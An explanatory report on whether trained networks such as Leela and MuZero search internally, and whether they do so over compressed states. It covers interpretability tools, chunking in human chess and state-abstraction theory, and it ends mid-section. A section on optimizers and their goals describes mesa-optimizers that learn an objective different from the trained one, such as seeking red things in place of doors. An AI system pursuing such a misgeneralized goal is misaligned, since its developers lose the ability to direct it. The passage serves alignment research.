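# Do neural networks plan by searching over compressed representations?

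## What search is, and what can be seen inside a network

In computer science, a system searches when it generates candidate states, actions or plans, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to pick one or to generate better ones. Programmers have built chess engines this way since the first ones. Nobody writes a search procedure into a neural network, yet trained networks choose well in chess, box-pushing puzzles and rhyming verse, where a good choice seems to depend on what comes later. Researchers examine these networks to learn whether training has produced something like search inside them and, if it has, what that search runs over.

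*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle as its running example. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The first move gives up a knight and is good only because of the rook move that follows. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a policy network, which outputs a probability for each possible move. This network picks the knight move in a single run from input to output, without a program around it trying out moves.

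In that run, the network may have computed that the pawn takes the knight and the rook then mates, or it may only have matched the position to others in which a knight sacrifice had turned out well. If it did compute those consequences, it may have represented them as whole boards or as something coarser.

Planning and look-ahead both differ from search. Planning means choosing what to do now by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. Look-ahead is weaker than search because it requires only that information about specific future moves influence the present choice. A network that followed the line knight, pawn, rook without comparing it to any other line would be looking ahead but not searching.

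### States, actions and values

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists the parts of a search problem. A state contains all the information needed to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the goal has been reached. Each state has a set of available actions. A function takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and the part of a system that computes this function is its transition model. The problem also has a start state and a goal test, which in chess checks for checkmate.

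*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists what a chess state has to include: where every piece stands, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. This is a literal state, a complete configuration of the problem as the input gives it. Even a literal state depends on someone's choice of what to leave out. For example, the state of the textbook's delivery robot includes its own location and the locations of the parcels, but not the colour of the floor. A compressed representation, or abstract state, goes further by merging or dropping distinctions between literal states, or by coding parts of the problem separately.

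Few searches reach the end of the game, so a program also needs a value function, which scores how good a state is. Shannon's example function adds up material (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. To account for the opponent's choices, Shannon used the rule now called minimax. White assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, and chooses the move whose worst reply is least bad. In his example, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. The worst outcomes for the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees at least +1.

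The knight sacrifice loses White three points by Shannon's count. A program using that count finds the win only if it searches as far as the rook move. With a better value function it could stop sooner, and with a perfect one it would need to search only one move deep, as Shannon pointed out. Nim has a perfect value function, a short calculation on binary numbers, but nobody knows one for chess. Evaluation and search can therefore partly substitute for each other, which is a large part of why strong play alone does not show how a network chooses its moves.

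### Ways of going through the tree

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead therefore gives 900 lines of play, and looking four moves ahead (two by each side) gives 810,000. For a whole game of 40 moves by each side, he estimated 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He also considered a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every possible position, which would need no search but roughly 10⁴³ entries. Nobody can build either machine, so every real player falls somewhere between exhaustive search and pure lookup.

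Search algorithms differ mainly in the order in which they explore the tree. Breadth-first search always extends the oldest unfinished path, so it covers everything one move away, then everything two moves away, and so on. This guarantees a solution with the fewest steps if one exists, but time and memory grow exponentially with the length of that solution (same textbook, *Uninformed Search Strategies*). Depth-first search extends the newest path (last in, first out; UC Irvine lecture slides, 2013), following one line as far as it goes before backing up to try another. It needs little memory but can spend a long time in a branch with no solution.

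Bidirectional search works forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time, until the two searches meet. If every state has b successors and the goal is k steps away, the work is proportional to 2b^(k/2), compared with b^k for breadth-first search in one direction, according to *Search Refinements*, a section of the same textbook's third edition. In a puzzle with four possible moves per turn and a solution twenty moves long, that is about two million paths compared with about a trillion. The method needs a manageable set of goal states and a way to run the moves in reverse, so it suits box-pushing puzzles with marked targets much better than chess, which has an enormous number of possible checkmate positions.

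Monte Carlo tree search explores a game tree in rounds. Each round starts at the current position and moves down the tree, preferring moves that look good or that earlier rounds have rarely tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update every move along the path. After many rounds, the program plays the move it has visited most often. In modern engines, a network supplies the initial preferences among moves and the value estimates. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) gives about 10,000 rounds per move for DeepMind's AlphaZero and between about 100 and 1,000 for the system it introduces.

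### What a network has to work with

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The numbers the layers compute for a given input are called activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Leela's policy network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it handles each of the board's 64 squares the way a language model handles a word. It has 15 layers, each of which produces a list of 768 numbers for every square. Within each layer, 24 components called attention heads carry information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. In the puzzle, what the network computes about the pawn and the rook can therefore affect the knight move's score only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square by the last layer.

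A fifteen-layer transformer applies the same fifteen layers to every chess position, whether it calls for an obvious recapture or a deep combination. *Searching for Search*, an essay that came out of work at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes two limits of this design. A transformer can take only a fixed number of sequential steps in a forward pass. It also has no loop, so it can't call one evaluation function repeatedly as an ordinary program can, and would have to learn a separate copy for each layer that needed one. Both limits make anything like Shannon's exhaustive procedure less likely. They are weaker evidence against a wide, shallow search, because each layer updates all 64 squares in parallel.

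Other networks do have a loop, called recurrence. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The network has three layers, runs through them three times for every move, and carries its memory over from one move to the next. Each pass uses the same weights, so the network can apply a single learned routine repeatedly to its own earlier results. The agent is model-free, meaning that it learned from reward alone, with no transition model or search procedure built in. Bush and colleagues ask whether it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Older definitions of planning would have excluded this agent because they required an explicit model of the world.

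### Search inside, search outside, search on the page

Most of the famous game-playing systems search from outside the network. A separate program keeps the tree and calls the network, perhaps thousands of times, to evaluate positions. This helps enormously. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports on a small network with a rating of 1,658 Elo when it plays without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which weak players stand near 500 and the best humans near 3,000.)

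Networks can also be strong without such help. The network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reaches 2,374 Elo and solves 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles using one forward pass per move. The two papers measured Elo against different opponents, so their ratings are not directly comparable. Monroe and colleagues also tested the network with an outside search one move deep, running it on the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best predicted result. This raised the rating to 2,466 and the puzzle score to 97.2%.

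The outside search shapes the network through training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the Leela engine generates games by playing against itself with Monte Carlo tree search, and how the policy network then learns to match the share of visits each move received. The network must therefore reproduce in one forward pass the result of a search that used hundreds. It might do this by learning to search, or by learning which features of a position tend to go with the moves that the search visits most.

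A language model can also write its search out as text. Schultz and colleagues trained one to list moves, give the resulting positions and their values, and work back to a choice, all in one string. Each piece of text takes another forward pass, so the cap on sequential steps no longer limits the search in the same way, and anyone can read the candidate moves. Schultz and colleagues call this "internal" search because no outside program controls it. The name is confusing here because the open question about the knight sacrifice concerns search within the forward pass, where there is no text to read.

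### Five tools on one puzzle

Researchers instead have the activations, all of which they can record and change. They mostly use five tools to do this, and the knight sacrifice can illustrate each one.

A probe is a small classifier trained to identify some property from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one on thousands of puzzles to predict the best move two turns ahead. On this puzzle, the test is whether the probe can recover "rook to h4" from activations the network computed before the knight moved.

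Activation patching replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another. The experimenter runs the network on the puzzle, then on a copy altered at one square, h6, in a way that changes the network's preferred move. The experimenter then runs the original puzzle again, but replaces the activations at h4 in one layer with those from the altered copy's run. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the activations at h4 held information the choice depended on. Papers usually report this effect as a change in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the move's probability; a fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%.

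Ablation removes a component, or fixes it at zero or at its average, to find out what depended on it. For example, one of Leela's attention heads can carry information from h4, the square of the later rook move, to g6, the square of the immediate knight move. The strength of that link is a single number. Setting it to zero and rerunning the puzzle shows how much the knight move relied on the link.

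Steering adds to an internal representation, or scales it, in order to change behaviour in a predicted way. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, work on a newer Leela network and use the formula

h′ = h + α · a · W

where h is the original activations, W is the direction that stands for some feature, a is how active the feature is, and α is the experimenter's dial. Suppose that one such feature stood for "a rook can give mate on h4". Setting α to 1 would double it, and the knight sacrifice ought to become more likely. Setting α to −1 subtracts the feature altogether, which amounts to ablation.

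The logit lens feeds the activations after an intermediate layer directly to the output stage, which gives the move the network would have played had it stopped there. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the method to Leela and applied it to a puzzle with the same outline as this one: a knight sacrifice, a pawn capture and then mate. At the input, the highest-ranked moves are queen moves. In the early layers they are captures, at layer 9 a check, and at layer 12 a quiet rook move, all of which lose. The sacrifice ranks first only at the end. On the g6 puzzle, the same method would show the layer at which the knight move becomes the highest-ranked.

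None of these tools detects search itself, and the same reading can fit more than one account of what the network is doing. The first of three accounts is that networks search over compressed representations, generating and evaluating candidates that are groups of situations, partial plans, constraints or concepts. The second is that they search over literal states, so their activations encode particular future boards, such as the one with the pawn on g6 and the rook on h4. The third is that they do not search at all, and the knight move comes from heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of the present position to a choice without working out what happens next.

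## The case for search over compressed representations

Nicholas Kees and janus (a pseudonym) set out the case that networks search over compressed representations in *Searching for Search*, which they published in November 2022. They describe the essay as a loose collection of thoughts and confusions, so readers have to assemble the argument themselves. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

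1. Listing literal states and scoring each one costs more than a single forward pass allows.
2. A process that ends with one answer out of 2^N candidates has done N bits of selection, and recoding the problem can supply many of those bits at once.
3. Training rewards cheap codes.
4. A network that searches will therefore probably search over its own concepts.

The conclusion concerns only networks that search. A network that played chess entirely by heuristics would not refute it.

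### What one forward pass can afford

Shannon counted 810,000 lines for two moves by each side, already too many for a fifteen-layer network to search exhaustively. People can't search that way either. Kees and janus point out that humans rarely list and score complete solutions, and instead work with abstractions of the problem or with its constraints.

However, the limited compute in a forward pass still leaves room for a short list of literal states. John Tromp, on the website *John's Chess Playground*, estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so about 148 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Each layer of Leela's policy network produces 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers, which seems ample for representing several whole boards. The knight sacrifice on g6 involves only three future positions, and a network could represent all three in full. But it can't represent hundreds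 of thousands of boards and pick out those three by comparison, so something else has to narrow down the candidates first.

### Where the bits come from

Counting in bits makes it possible to measure that narrowing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring a process by how small a target it hits within how large a space. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the formula:

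bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Getting the second-best of eight outcomes therefore takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The N bits in Kees and janus's argument are the special case where only one of 2^N candidates is good enough.

In a small box-pushing puzzle with two boxes, the player can step in four directions, so there are 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten steps. Suppose sixteen of them solve the puzzle, all with the same two pushes, and differ only in how the player walks to each box. Finding one of the sixteen takes 20 − 4 = 16 bits.

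We can recode the problem so that each candidate is a list of pushes and a simple routine handles the walking. Two boxes and four directions give eight possible pushes, so there are 64 plans with two pushes. One of them works, and finding it takes 6 bits. If 48 of the 64 plans push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck, a rule against doing so leaves 16 plans, and finding the one that works takes 4 bits.

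| What the search runs over | Candidates | Solutions | Bits still to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of ten steps | 1,048,576 | 16 | 16 |
| Plans of two pushes | 64 | 1 | 6 |
| Plans that avoid the corners | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Recoding supplies 12 of the 16 bits needed to find a solution before the search evaluates any plans, so a random guess succeeds one time in 16 instead of one time in 65,536. Good solutions fill a larger share of the compressed space, which is why Kees and janus suggest that a network could use it to generate candidates.

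The arithmetic is correct, but the twelve bits depend on first working out that the walking doesn't matter and that corners are traps. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish work done by training, which tunes the network in advance, from work the network does while it runs, by selecting among actions. A good code shifts some of this work, measured in bits, from the running network to training. If training did all sixteen bits of it, only one candidate would remain, and the network would be applying a heuristic rather than searching.

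There is therefore no sharp line between searching over a very good code and using heuristics without search. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point in a 2022 comment thread about learned search. A model limited to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, but then "most of the action" lies in how it came up with those plans. Choosing one plan from 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of information and choosing one from a million takes about 20, so the other 312 would come from whatever generated the million.

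### Chunks on the chessboard

Kees and janus's main evidence that minds recode problems this way comes from human chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

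Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who recalls more than twenty pieces must be storing four or five in each chunk.

By a common estimate, a master knows around 50,000 chunks, so five chunks can describe at most 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, different boards. That is fewer than one in 10²¹ of the legal positions, so such a code should fail on random boards. It works in real games because they keep returning to a tiny fraction of the legal positions.

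Later work corrected the result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that used random boards. The strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's study, which had only three players. The advantage was small, roughly one extra piece per 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found the same pattern in other fields, including music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjustment for unpublished weak results.

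Kees and janus therefore overstate the result when they say that the advantage "completely disappears". This barely weakens their argument, because chunking predicts a small advantage. A few familiar patterns turn up by chance even on a shuffled board, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

*Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) reports evidence that chunks include the location of their pieces, so the same pattern shifted across the board is a different chunk. This fits less well with Kees and janus's suggestion that many useful chess concepts ignore the exact squares. A piece is pinned, for example, when it can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, wherever on the board this happens. Masters may well use concepts like the pin, but the memory experiments are not evidence for them.

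The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that chunks explain how players remember positions but leave out the search they need to choose good moves. He and a colleague had found that players' skill correlated with how well they searched for the best move in random positions, but not with how well they recalled those positions. Gobet and Simon replied that recognition happens again at every step of the search. A player makes a move in the "mind's eye", sees new patterns in the resulting position, and gets ideas for further moves from them. A memory test on the starting position doesn't measure this later recognition.

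On that account, chunks suggest which moves to examine, but the player still steps through future positions one by one. Strong players search slightly deeper than weak ones but no more widely, which is consistent with good suggestions narrowing the search. This supports the claim that compressed codes supply most of the bits. It gives less support to the claim that the candidates themselves are compressed, since the position the player imagines might be fairly complete.

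The analogy between people and networks is loose because their limits differ. A human player can hold only about five items in short-term memory but has plenty of time, while Leela's policy network has ample capacity in each layer but few layers. Both limits favour compression, but they might lead to different compressed representations.

### Candidates that are not solutions

Chunks compress the solution space, so each candidate is still a position or a plan, in shorter form. Kees and janus also describe searches over constraints, where the candidates may not be solutions. In chess, these could be threats. If White threatens mate on h4, every acceptable plan for Black has to deal with that threat. If Black has 30 legal moves and only three stop the mate, noticing the threat supplies 3.3 bits before Black has considered any particular move. A player can weigh "deal with the mate on h4" against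 other threats and decide which matters most, even though it is neither a move nor a position.

Constraints also split problems into parts. Someone planning a long trip will probably need to book a flight and get to the airport, wherever they are going. They can solve each part separately, and the same parts come up again on the next trip. A search of this kind might not represent a complete plan until the end.

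*Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*, by Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens, describes a program for Go-Moku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15-by-15 board. They combined threat-space search, which searches over threats, with a second new search method to establish the result of perfect play in two common variants of the game. This shows that searching over threats can be powerful, although here people chose threats as the units and wrote the search procedure.

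Kees and janus speculate about a version that might suit a transformer. Transformers seem to form candidate answers in early layers and refine them later. A network could use an early candidate to discover a constraint ("this move allows mate"), use the constraint to find a better candidate, and repeat this through the layers. They offer no evidence that any network does this.

If threats count as candidates, it is hard to say what doesn't count as search. Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) addresses this problem. A search can run over actions, outcomes, points in between, or properties that many options share. It can also mix these, so its candidates may not be comparable with one another. Hudson wrote a definition that covers all of these cases but concluded that it was too broad to help anyone find search in a network. Requiring a search to evaluate its candidates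 helps somewhat, because a network that meets each threat with a fixed response then counts as using a heuristic rather than searching over threats.

### Whether training favours such codes

Kees and janus take much of their case about training from Hubinger and colleagues, who give two reasons why training might produce a network that searches. One is that search copes well with variety. In their simplified model, an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, and building a network that can do x bits of search while it runs costs f(x) of them. Each situation then receives

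(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, because training has to spread its effort over all N situations while the running network can concentrate on the one in front of it. Suppose P is 1,000 and a 5-bit search costs 200 bits to build. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 8 + 5 = 13 with it, so search pays. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 80 + 5 = 85 with it, so it doesn't. Chess positions vary enormously, which puts chess on the side where search pays.

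Their other reason is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. A method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn of a long maze. Kees and janus give a chess example, in which a short program that looks ahead could in principle replace a thick book of openings.

Both reasons support search, but neither supports searching over *compressed* states. The shortest chess program that searches looks much like Shannon's and runs over literal positions. Adding a vocabulary of 50,000 chunks would make it longer. The argument for compressed candidates depends on their saving computation rather than storage, because literal search takes more computation than the fixed length of a forward pass allows.

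However, the procedure that takes the least computation to run is usually one that doesn't search at all. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect that penalizing running time would make learned search less likely, because more of the computation would happen during training, leaving the network with ready-made heuristics. They thought it already made sense for many networks of 2019 to work this way, since developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. This is the weakest point in the case for compressed search, because the same limit that pushes a network away from literal states could lead it to use heuristics instead of search.

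They considered chess a likely exception. They guessed that a network trained by reward alone to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's policy network doesn't test that guess directly, because it learned from an outside search.

A network can at least carry out the kind of search that Kees and janus have in mind. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, an agent whose designers built in a tree search over learned internal representations of states instead of the states themselves. Because the designers supplied the search, TreeQN doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. The inference from the premises to the conclusion is plausible where a task is too varied for heuristics and the network has enough layers, or a loop, to compare a few candidates. It also assumes that the representations keep the distinctions on which a good plan depends.

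### Optimizers and their goals

Much of the interest in learned search comes from worries about what an AI system might pursue. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on a system's internal process rather than its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

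A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one its developers used in training. In one example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors, or for red things. Only a maze with blue doors would reveal the difference. An agent that searches could be very good at reaching the wrong target.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed a way to align a network if it contains a general-purpose search process. Researchers could find that process and the network's internal concept for what they want (the user's intention, for instance), then make that concept the search's target. Wentworth called this retargeting the search. It would remove the mismatch between the trained objective and the learned one, although people would still have to choose a good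 target.

Retargeting a search requires a goal that is separate from the search machinery, as it is in hand-written searches. For example, A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, takes the destination as an input, so changing the destination redirects the search. Kees and janus argue that learned searches may have this structure too, even when the network has only one overall goal, because a search that breaks a problem into parts needs a different target for each part. But they admit that nobody knows what a target would look like in a search that moves between threats, positions and subproblems.

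Shah and Wentworth disagreed about this in the comment thread. A\* uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore. Shah expected a trained network to have tuned its equivalent of those estimates to its original goal, so that changing the goal would leave most of the machinery working towards the old one. Wentworth answered that general methods can produce such estimates for many goals. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance from any point to any destination. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose knowledge of which positions tend to win would no longer help if its goal became having as many pawns as possible.

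If, as in the earlier count, 312 of 332 bits come from a generator, and training has fitted that generator to the old goal, a new goal affects only the last 20. A highly compressed search would therefore be the hardest to retarget, unless the code describes the environment in a way that also serves other goals. *Searching for Goals* reports some evidence against retargeting, from a small test on a reinforcement learning agent in a toy world. The experimenter could partly redirect the agent's goal-dependent reflexes, but the agent had no long-range reasoning to retarget. A larger agent might differ.

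### Why compressed candidates would be hard to find

Kees and janus warn that search over compressed representations would be harder to detect. Researchers will probably look for familiar things, such as future board positions or lists of moves, but a network that works with its own concepts could search over combinations of them that have no obvious counterpart on the board. Compression also removes the regularities that distinguish a meaningful code from noise, much as a compressed file looks more random than the text it contains.

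A failure to find future boards in a network's activations would therefore count much more against search over literal states than against search over compressed ones. This also makes the compressed view harder to refute, since its supporters can always suppose that the candidates take a form no probe was trained to recognise. For an experiment to support their view, they have to name a concept in advance, such as a particular threat or a planned push, and predict how the network's choice will change when someone alters that concept.

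## What a compressed state must keep for planning to work

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each literal state s to an abstract state φ(s). If φ sends two literal states to the same abstract state, a planner using abstract states can't tell them apart. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) explains how to turn such a function into a smaller planning problem. Each abstract state stands for a group of literal states. The reward for an action in a group is a weighted average of the rewards for that action across the group's members, and the chance of moving from one group to another is averaged the same way. The planner solves this smaller problem, and an agent in the original problem takes the action the plan gives for the group containing its current state. How well this works depends on which distinctions between literal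 states φ drops.

### Four rooms and a key

For example, a building might have four square rooms of 25 cells each. Room A is at the bottom left, B at the bottom right, C at the top left and D at the top right. Doors connect C to A, A to B, and B to D, each in the middle of a wall. There is no door between C and D. An agent starts in the outer corner of A and must reach D, moving one cell at a time.

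The shortest route takes 12 steps. With four directions at each step, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, sequences of that length. A search that records which cells it has already reached considers far fewer possibilities, but it may still have to examine most of the 100 cells. If the planner tracks only which room the agent is in, the 100 states become 4.

The actions have to change as well. If the state specifies only that the agent is in A, "one step east" has no definite result, because it leads into B from just one of the 25 cells. So the abstract actions are "take the next door anticlockwise" and "take the next door clockwise", and a fixed routine handles the walk to the door. The route to D now takes two actions, and there are only four possible two-action plans.

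The saving grows quickly as the agent has more to track. If it must also deliver two parcels, each of which could be in any cell, there are 100³ (one million) literal states but only 4³ (64) abstract ones.

Now suppose the door from B to D is locked and the key is in C. A literal state must include whether the agent has the key, so there are 200 of them. The four-room code leaves this out, so it merges "in B with the key" and "in B without it". If both count equally in the average, the door opens half the time in the abstract model. The best abstract plan is therefore to go to B and try the door until it opens, which should take two tries on average. An agent that follows this plan without the key will keep trying the door forever. To reach D, it has to get the key from C first, which means starting in the opposite direction.

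Adding one bit that records whether the agent has the key fixes the code. The code then has eight abstract states for 200 literal ones, still a 25-fold reduction. The code's size therefore mattered much less than which distinction it left out.

### What has to survive the merging

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted abstractions by what they preserve. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of a planning problem with states, actions, rewards and possibly random results. The same researchers restate the theory in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* and list five types of abstraction, which the table below orders from finest to coarsest. A policy here is any rule that picks an action in each state, and the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

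| Two states may merge only if they share | Is the best abstract plan also best in the original problem? |
|---|---|
| the reward and the resulting group for every action | Yes |
| the value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| the value of every action, given the best choices afterwards | Yes |
| the best action and its value | Yes |
| the best action | Not always |

The eight-state code for the building meets the strictest of these conditions, as long as going through a door always counts as the same effort. For each action, all 25 cells in a group then give the same reward and lead to the same next group.

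Looser conditions on what a code must preserve let it merge more states. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid world with two extra variables, a colour and a counter, each of which can take d values. The agent can change either one at a cost, but doing so never helps. The cost of changing the colour depends on the current colour, so a code that preserves the value of every action must keep the colour, though it can drop the counter. A code that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. If d is 10, the two variables multiply the number of states by 100. The first code reduces that factor to 10, and the second removes it.

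The last row of the table is the exception, as the building example shows. With every door open again and each passage costing 1, reaching D costs 1 from B, 2 from A and 3 from C. A porter in each room offers to carry the agent straight to D for half a unit more than walking, which is 1.5 from B, 2.5 from A and 3.5 from C. Walking anticlockwise is the best action in all three rooms, so a code that keeps only the best action merges them into one. In the merged room, walking anticlockwise reaches D one time in three, so the expected cost of walking is 3, while the porter costs 2.5 on average. The planner therefore always hires the porter, even though walking would cost half a unit less from every room.

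The planner goes wrong because the merged code doesn't record progress. Going from C to A brings the agent closer to D, but in the abstract problem the agent hasn't moved. If the code had also kept the value of the best action, it would have separated the rooms, since that value differs between them.

An agent that ignored the planner and took the action the code is based on would have chosen correctly in every room. A code that keeps only the best action, which this report calls a heuristic, already determines the choice and leaves nothing to search. Planning with it can at best reproduce that choice, and in the building, planning made the choice worse.

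The coarser the code, therefore, the more it acts as a heuristic. With the finest codes in the table, the planner still has to work out where each sequence of actions leads. Coarser codes build more of the answer into the states, but finding out which states share their best action and its value normally means solving the problem first. Walsh and colleagues accept this extra work if the code can be reused. Their algorithm solves a sample of related problems, finds which features mattered in any of them, and ignores the rest when planning in a new one. Training can likewise do this work once for a network.

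### How much an imperfect code can cost

Exact agreement between states is rare. Even in the building, the cells of room B are between one and seven steps from D, so if every step has a cost, merging them is only approximately right. Abel and colleagues asked how much an agent can lose in such cases. Suppose that φ merges two states only if, for each action, the values in the two states differ by at most ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, then from every state

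value of the best policy − value of the abstract plan ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof first bounds the error in an action's estimated value. Merging shifts this value by at most ε at each time step, and the discounted errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). When the planner compares two actions, it may overrate one and underrate the other by that amount each, so a single choice can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent makes another choice at every later step, and the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

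In the experiments γ was 0.95, so the bound on lost reward is 800ε and the most reward an agent could collect is 20. The bound is 8 when ε is 0.01. When ε is 0.025 it is 20, which is all the reward available, so it guarantees nothing. Actual losses were much smaller. In Taxi, a test problem where the agent picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations, values of ε between 0.02 and 0.025 shrank the problem without any loss of reward.

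Beyond that point, the Taxi agent's performance dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attributed the drop to the problem having a goal, since the agent earns nothing once the code loses a fact needed to reach it. In a problem with 100 states and random transitions, many policies were nearly as good as the best one, and performance declined smoothly as the code became coarser.

Chess puzzles and Sokoban look more like Taxi than like the random problem, because a single misplaced piece or box can decide whether a plan works. The locked door is an extreme case. An agent in B is one passage from D if it has the key, but five if it must first go through A to C and back to get it. These two states have very different values, so a code with a small ε cannot merge them.

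### MuZero's learned states

So far, people have chosen what to merge. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced a system, MuZero, that learns its own abstract states and searches over them. They built it at DeepMind as a successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search relies on a simulator that knows the rules, so each node in its tree is a real position. MuZero learns three functions instead:

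- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In chess, the observations are the last 100 board positions.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns a reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). This is the transition model.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each move and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

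In the knight sacrifice example from the start of this report, h would encode the current position once. The search would give g that hidden state and the move "knight to g6", then feed the result back into g with the pawn capture, and feed that result back with the rook move. If training has gone well, f then returns a value close to a certain win, without the program having to produce a board with a pawn on g6.

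An ordinary program decides which lines to examine, using Monte Carlo tree search. At each node it weighs moves that have done well against those it has rarely tried, by following the move a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the probability that f gave it, and c is a weight that changes slowly. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves at that node. Each round calls g and f once, at the new node it adds to the tree. MuZero runs 800 rounds per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

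The program applies the rules of chess only at the root of the tree, where it excludes illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, no rule prevents the search from moving a piece that isn't there or playing on after checkmate. This works because f soon learns to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in its training games.

To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of a past game, encodes the first position, and applies g to the next five moves that the players made. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

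loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over steps 0 to 5

The loss also includes a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. In board games, the value target is the final result, and the policy target is each move's share of visits in the search, as with Leela. No part of the loss compares a hidden state with a board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition model has no target of its own. It learns only through the rewards, values and policies that follow from it.

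MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, without being given the rules. It also beat the previous best Atari agent, which was model-free, in 42 of 57 games. Search over learned hidden states can therefore support superhuman play, including in chess, where small details of the position matter.

MuZero's hidden states can be large. In Atari, h reduces about 1.2 million input numbers to 9,216. In chess, a hidden state has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. That is far more than it takes to identify any legal position, so MuZero has room to keep every distinction between boards, although its training doesn't require it to.

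### Right about value, free about the rest

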